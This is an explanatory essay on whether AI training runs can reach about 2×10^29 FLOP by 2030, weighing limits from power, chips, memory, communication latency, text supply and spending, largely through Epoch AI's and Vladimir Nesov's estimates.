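Carey, Lohn and Musser worked out when a training run would cost more than anyone could pay. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI set cost aside and estimated how large a run the supply of electricity and chips could support by 2030. The answer was about 2×10^29 FLOP, which is also the size training runs would reach by then if their compute grew fourfold each year. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced only rudimentary text.

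The researchers estimated separate limits for power, chips, training data and communication delays. Each range in the table is an 80% interval, meaning they thought there was an 80% chance that the true limit was inside it.

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of 2×10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3×10^29 | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| Power across several sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 0.1 to 10 |
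| Chips | 10^29 to 5×10^30 | 0.5 to 25 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 0.3 to 1,000 |
| Communication delays | 3×10^30 to 10^32 | 15 to 500 |

Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. The data limit is the least certain, but the middle of its range is well above that of power or chips.

On a logarithmic scale, 2×10^29 FLOP is the midpoint of the range for power across several sites. Taken literally, that gives a training run of this size about even odds. Epoch AI called such a run likely, which may still be fair because the estimate counts only the growth in power supply that utilities and analysts were already forecasting. At the bottom of the range, the largest run would be a tenth as big, and training compute would fall behind the trend about 20 months earlier, around the end of 2028.

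### From gigawatts to FLOP

One gigawatt (GW) is about what the largest aluminium smelters draw. In 2024, the press reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a data-centre campus of up to 5 GW. The training run that such a campus could support in 2030 follows from four steps:

1. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. So 5 GW can power about 2.9 million H100s.
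2. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to do about four times as much computing per watt. The same 5 GW would then run the equivalent of 11.8 million H100s.
3. An H100 performs up to 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that doubles the speed of the 16-bit format. If chips reach 40% of their top speed in practice, each H100-equivalent delivers 8×10^14 operations a second.
4. The campus therefore performs 9.4×10^21 operations a second, which comes to 2.4×10^29 FLOP over 300 days.

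The run length matters as much as the power. A run of 100 days, which was typical in 2024, would give a third as much compute. The efficiency of future chips is also uncertain. The factor of four assumes gains of about 28% a year, the average for a broad set of chips since 2010. The leading AI chips have improved by 40% a year. At that rate, the factor over six years would be 7.5, which would nearly double the compute.

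The same calculation can estimate how much power a training run of a given size needs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, with 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. If chips become four times as efficient, the 8-bit format doubles their speed, and runs last three times as long, the larger run would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW.

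### One campus or several

Epoch AI concluded that a single campus could draw 1 to 5 GW. The campus could buy power directly from a neighbouring plant or take it from the local grid. Only 27 US power plants had a capacity above 2.5 GW in 2024, and long-term contracts probably committed much of their output to other customers. Epoch AI found just two US plants above 3 GW built since 2000, and one took five years to complete after receiving its permit. Even in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data-centre hub, the grid had only about 5 GW of connections for nearly 300 data centres, though the local utilities' plans implied about 10 GW by 2030.

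Spreading a training run over several sites gives it access to more power. Training data pass through the model in batches, and the sites need to exchange results only once per batch. Google has trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres.

Distance limits a training run spread across the US less than the volume of data does. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic ring linking the main US hubs, travel time would add about 110 milliseconds to each exchange. That still allows 240 million exchanges in 300 days, enough for a run of 6×10^31 FLOP. Because of the volume of data, a single network switch of 2024 would need about five seconds per exchange, which would limit the run to 3×10^28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches in parallel, and faster ones are coming. Accounting for both, Epoch AI put the limit at 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP.

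The researchers estimated the power available to such a network by subtracting non-AI uses from total US data centre capacity. That capacity was about 40 GW in 2024 and would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, up from about 3 GW. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get 8 GW.

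The 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the growth rate change it a lot. If total capacity grew by 12% a year, AI would get only 19 GW, and at 20% it would get 59 GW. This helps explain Epoch AI's wide range for a single run, from 2 to 45 GW.

The assumption that 80% of a company's capacity goes to one run also looks high. It is based on the reasoning that if compute quadruples every year, serving last year's models takes only a small part of this year's chips. But all of OpenAI's R&D took about half of its compute in 2025, and if a single run used half of a company's capacity, the estimate would drop from 8 GW to 5 GW.

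### How the power estimates have held up

Forecasts of AI's total power supply have since risen enough to offset that. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research organisation, found that US data centres could plausibly have more than 50 GW for AI by 2030. If half of a third of that went to one run, the run would again have about 8 GW.

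The same white paper forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Their power demand has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year and now exceeds 100 MW. The forecast assumes it will keep growing by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. The higher rate applies if developers stop lengthening their runs and add chips faster instead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reached a similar figure by extrapolating from a dataset of more than 500 machines. If that trend continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW and cost about $200 billion.

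These are forecasts of demand, so they can't show that the power will be available. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model supply in detail, and they doubted that it could reach the upper end of their range by 2030.

Construction since then is better evidence. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and the largest campus under development, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. That would slow the pace to a doubling about every ten months. If that slower pace continued, one campus would still have 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, enough to complete a run of 2×10^29 FLOP in six months. Construction often falls behind schedule, but companies may also announce larger sites before then.

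The leading laboratories' total power is growing even faster relative to what Epoch AI expected in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, and half of it powered a single training run for six months in 2028, the run would reach about 1.2×10^29 FLOP with the efficiency gains expected by then. That is more than half of the 2030 figure, about two years early. OpenAI may well have better uses for those chips, but it would have enough electricity for such a run.

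New power plants are affordable compared with the chips they supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that paying for all the gas plants they needed would raise AI developers' hardware costs by only about 20%. By 2030 the increase would be about 40%, because the price of computing falls faster than its power use. Gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, not counting permits.

Connecting new power plants to the grid takes longer. New US plants were waiting five years on average, transmission lines typically take about ten years, and large transformers can take two years to arrive. The plants in the queue had a combined capacity of 1,480 GW, more than the 1,200 GW of all existing US plants, although developers eventually withdraw most such applications. The US has added capacity quickly before, with a net increase of 250 GW in gas plants between 2000 and 2010. A power shortage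 would therefore be more likely to delay the largest training runs by a few years than to rule them out.

Most of these difficulties are local, because a campus of several gigawatts needs its power at a single site. Worldwide, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts AI's share of global electricity demand in 2030 at 1.2% in one passage and more than 2% in another, either of which would be modest.

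### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines three components, each with its own supply chain. Logic dies do the computing, and manufacturers cut them from silicon discs called wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it quickly to the logic dies. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic dies and does most of the packaging for AI chips. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

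Epoch AI expected in 2024 that packaging and memory would limit the production of AI chips. It projected that the number of chips made would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year. Together, these rates imply that the total computing power of newly made chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year.

The actual rate is inside that range. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Sales of other chips were still rising fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing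 power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps design them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The bottleneck in AI chip production has moved as suppliers expanded. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Packaging was the tightest component in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, which was faster than the 60% annual growth it had announced.

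Memory became the bottleneck in 2025. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion to $35 billion that year, but each newer chip also needs much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200 before it. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. All three suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

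The supply of advanced logic wafers is likely to tighten next. So far AI companies have obtained more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but that works only until they use most of the supply. If the total computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5 times a year and each chip improves by 44% a year, AI needs about 1.7 times as many wafers every year. Epoch AI expected the supply of advanced wafers to grow by 5% to 20% a year. At those rates, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 100% between late 2029 and early 2031. This could happen sooner, since newer chips are faster partly because they contain more silicon, or later if TSMC invests more heavily in new factories.

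Chips are not a serious obstacle to a single run of 2×10^29 FLOP. A six-month run would need about 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as were working worldwide at the end of 2025. Chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. If sales had stayed at that level, about 73 million would exist by the end of 2029, and a company with 22% of them could do the run.

If AI chip sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, the total sold would reach about 870 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. Running them all would take about 370 GW, even if every chip were as efficient as Epoch AI expected in 2030. With the faster efficiency gains of leading chips, it would still take about 200 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI considered a little over 100 GW of AI capacity plausible worldwide by 2030. Either much more power will be available than they thought, or chip sales will have to slow before the end of the decade.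 This supports the 2024 conclusion that power is a tighter limit than chips, but the limit applies mainly to the industry's total compute. The largest training run could keep growing for some time by taking a bigger share, since a leading run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while in progress.

Other uses will compete for that share. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The more a laboratory can earn by serving customers, the more revenue it gives up by putting its chips into one training run for six months.

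### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips and power, a training run can't be arbitrarily large, because parts of it have to happen in sequence. The model must finish one batch of data and update its parameters before starting the next. Within a batch, the data pass through the model's layers one at a time, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out corrections. Chips can share the work inside each layer, but starting a calculation and exchanging the results takes a few microseconds however many chips there are. Beyond some point, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, these delays take up most of the time and extra chips stop helping.

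A training run must last at least as long as the delay per layer times the number of layers times the number of batches. Each layer needs four large multiplications in each direction, or eight in all. A multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds to start and 9.2 to share between chips in the same server, which makes about 110 microseconds per layer. Epoch AI rounds this up to 120.

Larger models have more layers and need more data. Epoch AI assumed that the number of layers grows a little more slowly than the cube root of the number of parameters, and that a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. With batches of 60 million tokens, reportedly the largest that OpenAI used for GPT-4, the largest model that could be trained in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. With about 900 layers, it would take at least 0.11 seconds to process each batch, and it would need about 230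 million batches. Training it would take about 6×10^31 FLOP.

That is optimistic, because a run of this size would have to split each multiplication across chips in different servers. This raises the delay per layer to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7×10^30 FLOP.

On these assumptions, the size of the largest possible run is proportional to its duration raised to the power of about 1.6. Cutting a run from nine months to three therefore reduces the limit by more than a factor of five, while halving the delay per layer triples the limit.

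Engineers could raise the limit set by communication delays by building larger servers, connecting servers more directly or writing faster communication software, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. They might also use fewer layers, since some experiments have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. Larger batches would help too, but only up to a "critical batch size", beyond which adding data to a batch hardly improves the update. If the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the model's size, as some researchers conjecture, the limit rises about tenfold. Allowing for these uncertainties, Epoch AI puts the limit at 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP.

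The latency wall therefore won't limit training by 2030. If training compute reached 2×10^29 FLOP that year and kept quadrupling every year, it would reach the wall between about 2032 and 2035.

### How strong the case for 2030 is

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found no compelling reason for the growth of training compute to stop before 2030, and projected that the largest models would then use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. Taking Grok 4 as the 2025 baseline, that would be 5×10^29 FLOP, more than twice the 2024 estimate. Epoch thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy. It also thought the trend could break if AI automates much of AI research.

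Training compute can now grow more slowly than its recent rate of about 5 times a year and still reach the 2024 figure of 2×10^29 FLOP by the middle of 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, so reaching it requires growth of 3.3 times a year.

Todd's expectation of a slowdown after 2028 covers all the compute that drives AI progress, while Epoch AI's 2024 analysis covers only the largest single training run. Although they seem to disagree, both could be right if companies give their final runs a greater share of their chips.

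The evidence since 2024 has strengthened Epoch AI's case. Packaging expanded faster than TSMC had planned, single sites are growing quickly enough, and the leading laboratories are acquiring power ahead of schedule. The memory shortage is the main setback, but so far it hasn't pushed the growth of chip sales below the projected range. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030 now looks physically possible with some room to spare. The hardware would cost some $200 billion, however, and physical feasibility doesn't mean anyone will want to spend that much.

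### The next tenfold increase

Even if growth can be sustained through 2030, it may not continue in 2031. If training compute kept growing 4 times a year, the next tenfold increase, to 2×10^30 FLOP, would come only 20 months later.

Even with chips about 1.5 times as efficient by then, the run would need about 40 GW, up from 6 GW in 2030. That equals the capacity of all US data centres in 2024 and is about 40% of the AI capacity that Epoch AI and EPRI considered plausible for the whole world in 2030. A six-month run would occupy 160 million H100-equivalents, eight times all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025. The chips would have to come from an industry that may already be using most of the world's advanced wafers by then. If price-performance improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, the hardware would cost more than $1 trillion. The run would also come close to the low end of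 the range for the latency wall.

The same step would be easier at a slower pace. It would take two and a half years if compute grew 2.5 times a year, as chip sales do now, and almost seven years if compute grew 1.4 times a year. At 1.4 times a year, the power needed for the largest run would rise only slowly, because chips would become more efficient nearly as fast as the runs grew.

A company that wants to keep up the faster pace has to commit early. Epoch AI estimated that developers could obtain far more power than utilities were forecasting if they planned three to five years ahead. For a 40 GW run in 2032, the company would have to commit sometime from 2027 to 2029, before anyone has seen what a model trained with 2×10^29 FLOP can do.

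## How much text is left to train on

Training data was the least certain of the limits Epoch AI estimated in 2024. The low end of its range, 6×10^28 FLOP, is roughly what human-written text alone would support. The higher estimates depend on what other data models can usefully learn from.

### Why larger models need more text

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best results, a ratio now called "Chinchilla" after their model. At that ratio, the number of training tokens is D ≈ √(20C/6).

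The best amount of text therefore grows with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples every year, the dataset should double. The supply of web text grows far more slowly, at 3% a year according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

### Counting the web's text

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI study by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024). They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

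Much of this text is spam or repetitive filler. From experiments with filtered datasets, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without hurting performance. They then counted the usable part several times, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is about 300 trillion, their central estimate of the "effective stock". Their 90% range is 100 to 1,000 trillion.

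The demand projection averaged two forecasts. One started from the largest language-model datasets, at about 10 trillion tokens, and assumed they would keep growing 2.4 times a year, as they had in the past. The other derived dataset size from a compute forecast, using the formula above. Together, the forecasts gave a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Training the model that used it up would take about 5×10^28 FLOP.

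Two years earlier, in *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had expected high-quality text to run out around 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, roughly half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. Evidence that models can reuse text increased it another two to five times. Altogether the estimate rose about 30-fold, which makes the stock last just under four years longer if the amount of text used for training grows 2.4 times a year.

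Errors in the estimated stock therefore have a fairly small effect on the date. If the true figure were 1,000 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion, the text would last only about 16 months longer. Demand has stayed close to the forecast so far. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a year later Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout used 36 and 40 trillion. If datasets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027.

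Developers can also use up the stock sooner by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than the best ratio suggests so that it is cheaper to run. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the stock would run out in 2027. Text is also getting harder to access. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) reports a sharp rise in the number of data providers that block AI companies' crawlers.

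Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately, because developers could keep enlarging their models while training on the same dataset. In a toy calculation by Villalobos and colleagues, this allowed up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off.

### Sparse models need more text

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are instead "mixtures of experts", which contain many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few, so only the parameters active for that token use compute. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained such models with different shares of inactive parameters and found that, for the same compute, models with larger inactive shares learned better. The best ones had more parameters in total but fewer active ones,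 so the same compute could process more text.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimated how this affects the demand for text. He read the measurements by Abnar and colleagues as showing that a model with one in eight parameters active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as many. He also replaced the Chinchilla ratio with 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta had measured as best for the largest version of Llama 3. The model with one in 32 active then needs six times 40, or 240, tokens per active parameter, and the formula becomes D = √(240C/6).

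The table applies his ratios and the Chinchilla ratio to runs of four sizes. Quantities of text are in trillions of tokens.

| Training compute | Dense, 20 per parameter | 1 in 8 active, 120 per active parameter | 1 in 32 active, 240 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 41 | 100 | 140 |
| 4×10^27 FLOP | 115 | 280 | 400 |
| 5×10^28 FLOP | 410 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 2×10^29 FLOP | 820 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

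Nesov expected a training run of 4×10^27 FLOP to be possible in 2026, and one of 5×10^28 FLOP if a company built a $140 billion training system in 2028. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the first run would need 400 trillion tokens, more than all of Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, contains before filtering. At the same ratio, a run of 2.3×10^27 FLOP, less than five times the compute of Grok 4, would use up an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Dense models trained at the Chinchilla ratio would not use up that stock until 2.7×10^28 FLOP.

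The factor of six is a weak point because Abnar and colleagues' main plots describe runs of 10^20 FLOP, and Nesov extended their result by more than seven orders of magnitude. However, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) also found that sparser models learn better for the same compute, in tests at Amazon on models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. On a small cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive ran too inefficiently to finish the planned training in time. That limit is close to the 97% in Nesov's example, although *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) covers models with only one in 64 parameters active.

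These ratios also describe the best use of compute when text is unlimited. A laboratory short of text could make its model less sparse and give up some efficiency. Sparse designs are part of algorithmic progress, so a shortage of text would slow that progress.

### Repeating the same text

The evidence for repeating text comes mainly from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, and that the gains fell quickly after that. Nesov reads the same results as allowing about five passes with little loss, and up to fifteen with some benefit. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of the 400 trillion he wants for a run of 4×10^27 FLOP. A run of 5×10^28 FLOP would need about 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, which he thought would probably not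 work well.

Muennighoff and colleagues used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. One reader of Nesov's essay objected that very large datasets may already be repetitive, because they explain the same ideas in many different words. If so, further passes over them would help less. The reader thought the 2023 experiments hadn't tested this, though it would be easy to test.

Better training methods could get more out of each pass. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, too many passes made the models worse because they began to memorise the text. The researchers fixed this by using much stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages memorising, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. If the need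 for text doubles every year, that saving would offset more than two years of growth.

It is far from certain that this carries over to leading models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) extends such experiments to 3 billion tokens, still less than a ten-thousandth of the size of 2025 datasets, and doesn't cover mixtures of experts. Its best results can also require a prohibitive number of sequential training steps, which at a large scale would bring the latency wall closer.

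### Images, video and private text

The web has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The number of tokens they yield depends on how a model encodes them. Epoch AI assumed 22 tokens for each image or second of video, which gives about 400 trillion tokens, but some models at the time used 1,024 tokens for a single image. Villalobos and colleagues used different counts and estimated 1,650 trillion. If demand doubles every year, adding the lower estimate to the web's unfiltered text would meet demand for about ten more months, and adding the higher one would meet it for about two more years.

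This assumes that a model learns as much from a second of video as from 22 tokens of text. Training on speech and text together has improved results in some experiments. Video is certainly useful for training models that have to understand video, but there is little research on whether learning from it makes a model better at reasoning or programming.

Private messages and closed social networks contain perhaps another two quadrillion tokens. Using them would violate users' privacy, and competing companies own them. Even using all this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more is possible in principle. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

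### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already writing about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. But when researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones, the quality of the text fell, and it became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this problem, which is known as model collapse.

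Synthetic text works best where a program can check it. For example, a developer can generate many solutions to a programming problem, run the tests and keep only those that pass. Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to generate training data in general this way. Letting a model reason step by step improves its answers about as much as ten times more training compute would, but generating each answer then takes about ten times as much compute. A model could therefore write text good enough to train a successor with ten times its training compute, and writing that text would take about as much compute as training the successor. This would double the total compute needed, which is only about six months of growth if compute quadruples each year. Epoch AI called this very speculative, and nobody had yet shown that the approach works for pre-training a leading model.

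### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs very little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained on trillions of tokens generated from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. If this kind of training creates new abilities, compute can largely replace text. But if it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, pre-training, and therefore the supply of text, still limits what the model can do.

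A 2025 experiment by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University supports the second view. They compared base models, which had only been through pre-training, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. Each model got a set number of attempts at each problem and passed if at least one was correct. The versions with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. According to Nesov, changing the training method hardly moved the crossover point, and longer training sometimes lowered it. It looks as if reinforcement learning had made the models favour their most promising approaches and abandon others that occasionally worked.

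Nesov thought such a ceiling would be "crippling", because base models failed many important tasks even with 400 attempts. But the experiment covered at most 450 training steps, so it can't rule out new abilities from much longer training. A model given hundreds of attempts can also reach a correct final answer by lucky guessing.

Formal proofs remove the problem of guessing, because a program checks every step. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 86.6% of a standard set of problems with 1,024 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192, so its approaches evidently still had some variety. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because that discussion included no results for the base model with as many attempts, and reinforcement learning was only part of the system's training.

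Even if the ceiling is real, developers may be able to raise it in steps. Another reader of Nesov's essay suggested using reinforcement learning to make a model's rare successes common, training a new base model on the resulting solutions, and repeating the process. The new base model would have rare successes of its own to build on. This seems most plausible in mathematics and programming, where a program can filter out mistakes.

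AI's progress on FrontierMath by September 2026 and the coding agents of late 2025 make a low ceiling in mathematics and coding hard to believe. They don't show where the new abilities came from, because the leading laboratories also improved their base models. They also provide little evidence about subjects without checkable answers. How much compute reinforcement learning needs for each gain is a separate problem.

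### Whether text is holding training back in 2026

Leading laboratories rarely publish the size of their datasets, so most of the evidence on whether they are running out of text is indirect. Researchers now study how to train models with too little text. The "slowrun" benchmark, for example, gives every participant the same 100 million tokens and practically unlimited compute. Such work shows that researchers expect a shortage, but experiments this small can't show that one has begun.

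The known quantities suggest that text was not yet a hard limit for the largest runs of 2025. Even at 240 tokens per active parameter, a run the size of Grok 4 would need 140 trillion tokens, and five passes over a dataset of 40 trillion supply 200 trillion. A run of 4×10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, or five passes over 80 trillion. Those 80 trillion are close to all the good text on the indexed web, which Villalobos and colleagues' central figures imply is roughly 100 trillion tokens. The shift to reinforcement learning reduces the demand somewhat. If half the compute of such a run went to it, pre-training would need 280 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion.

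Data could well be the first limit on pre-training with human text. Power and chips could support a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030, but a run that used all of that compute on text would require 820 to 2,800 trillion tokens, and the effective stock is around 300 trillion.

Data is less likely than power or chips to limit the growth of training compute, because developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic text and video. In 2022, Epoch AI's staff estimated a chance of about 20% that a lack of data would significantly slow that growth by 2040. A shortage of text is more likely to reduce how much each additional unit of compute improves a model, especially in subjects where no program can check the answers.

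## How long spending on compute can keep multiplying

The largest technology companies could probably pay about $200 billion once for the hardware for a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP. But most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, and these companies couldn't keep multiplying their spending for many years after that.

### The price of a leading training system

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates what each generation of leading training systems costs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By 2024 the leading systems had 100,000 of the faster H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion, including buildings, power and networking. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion.

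On these figures, the computing speed of the leading system grows about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Its cost grows by a factor of 2.35 a year from 2024 to 2026. If that growth continued, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the first figure "borderline plausible" and thought the second probably couldn't happen unless AI had become much more capable by then. Carey used the same method in 2018, but with costs that grew far faster.

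Once companies stop raising their budgets, growth in computing speed drops from 3.55 times a year to about 1.4, the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Computing speed rises 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028 at the old rate, but the next 2,000-fold increase takes 22 years at the new rate, until about 2050.

Some readers of the essay thought it overstated the slowdown. One expected most of Nvidia's profit margin to disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that this saving comes only once. He worked out an upper limit on the saving for a system of H100s, which costs about $49,000 per chip with everything included. If 90% of the price of the servers were profit, removing it would save about $31,000 per chip, or 62%. The same budget would then buy 2.6 times as much computing, which would shorten the 22.5 years by only 2.8 years. If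 margins fell before 2030, growth would be faster during the boom and the later slowdown would look sharper.

Another reader estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of from budgets. He expected that each year after the boom, factories would produce 1.3 times as much silicon as the year before, and each unit of silicon would do 1.2 times as much computing. Compute would then multiply by 1.56 each year, and a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. But somebody has to pay for the extra silicon, and Nesov doubted that it would get cheaper, because manufacturing is becoming more complicated.

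The 22-year estimate also assumes that budgets stay flat. If they grew 3% a year after inflation, roughly in line with the economy, the wait would be about 21 years. At 10% a year, it would be a little under 18. Even the most generous of these corrections leaves growth at about a third of its old rate on a logarithmic scale.

The $140 billion system may be late. It would have the computing speed of about 15 million H100s, and at the pace of announced construction, no single campus will reach that speed until late 2029. A company could reach it sooner by spreading a training run over several sites.

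### Longer waits before an investment pays off

In a September 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho expected spending growth to slow gradually, because larger investments take longer to produce results. Nobody knows how much a system a thousand times larger would earn, so investors are likely to pay for a tenfold increase first, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. How soon they can make that decision depends on the lead time, the delay between deciding to invest in compute and using it.

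| What the investment requires | Size of a laboratory's investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
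| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold rise in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although one of their closing remarks implies eight months. They apply this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, an amount growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

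A delay of five years is about right if a company has to wait out the whole lead time at each tenfold increase in spending. A trillion dollars is 1.8 tenfold increases above $15 billion. Under the rule that each tenfold increase adds a year, the lead time rises by less than two years, from about two years at $15 billion to almost four at $1 trillion. But the waits add up, and an average of three years over 1.8 increases comes to a little over five years. With that delay, the value of OpenAI's compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year on average over the decade.

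So far, growth in spending has sped up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. At 2.2 times growth, it would spend about $35 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, a 3.8-fold increase.

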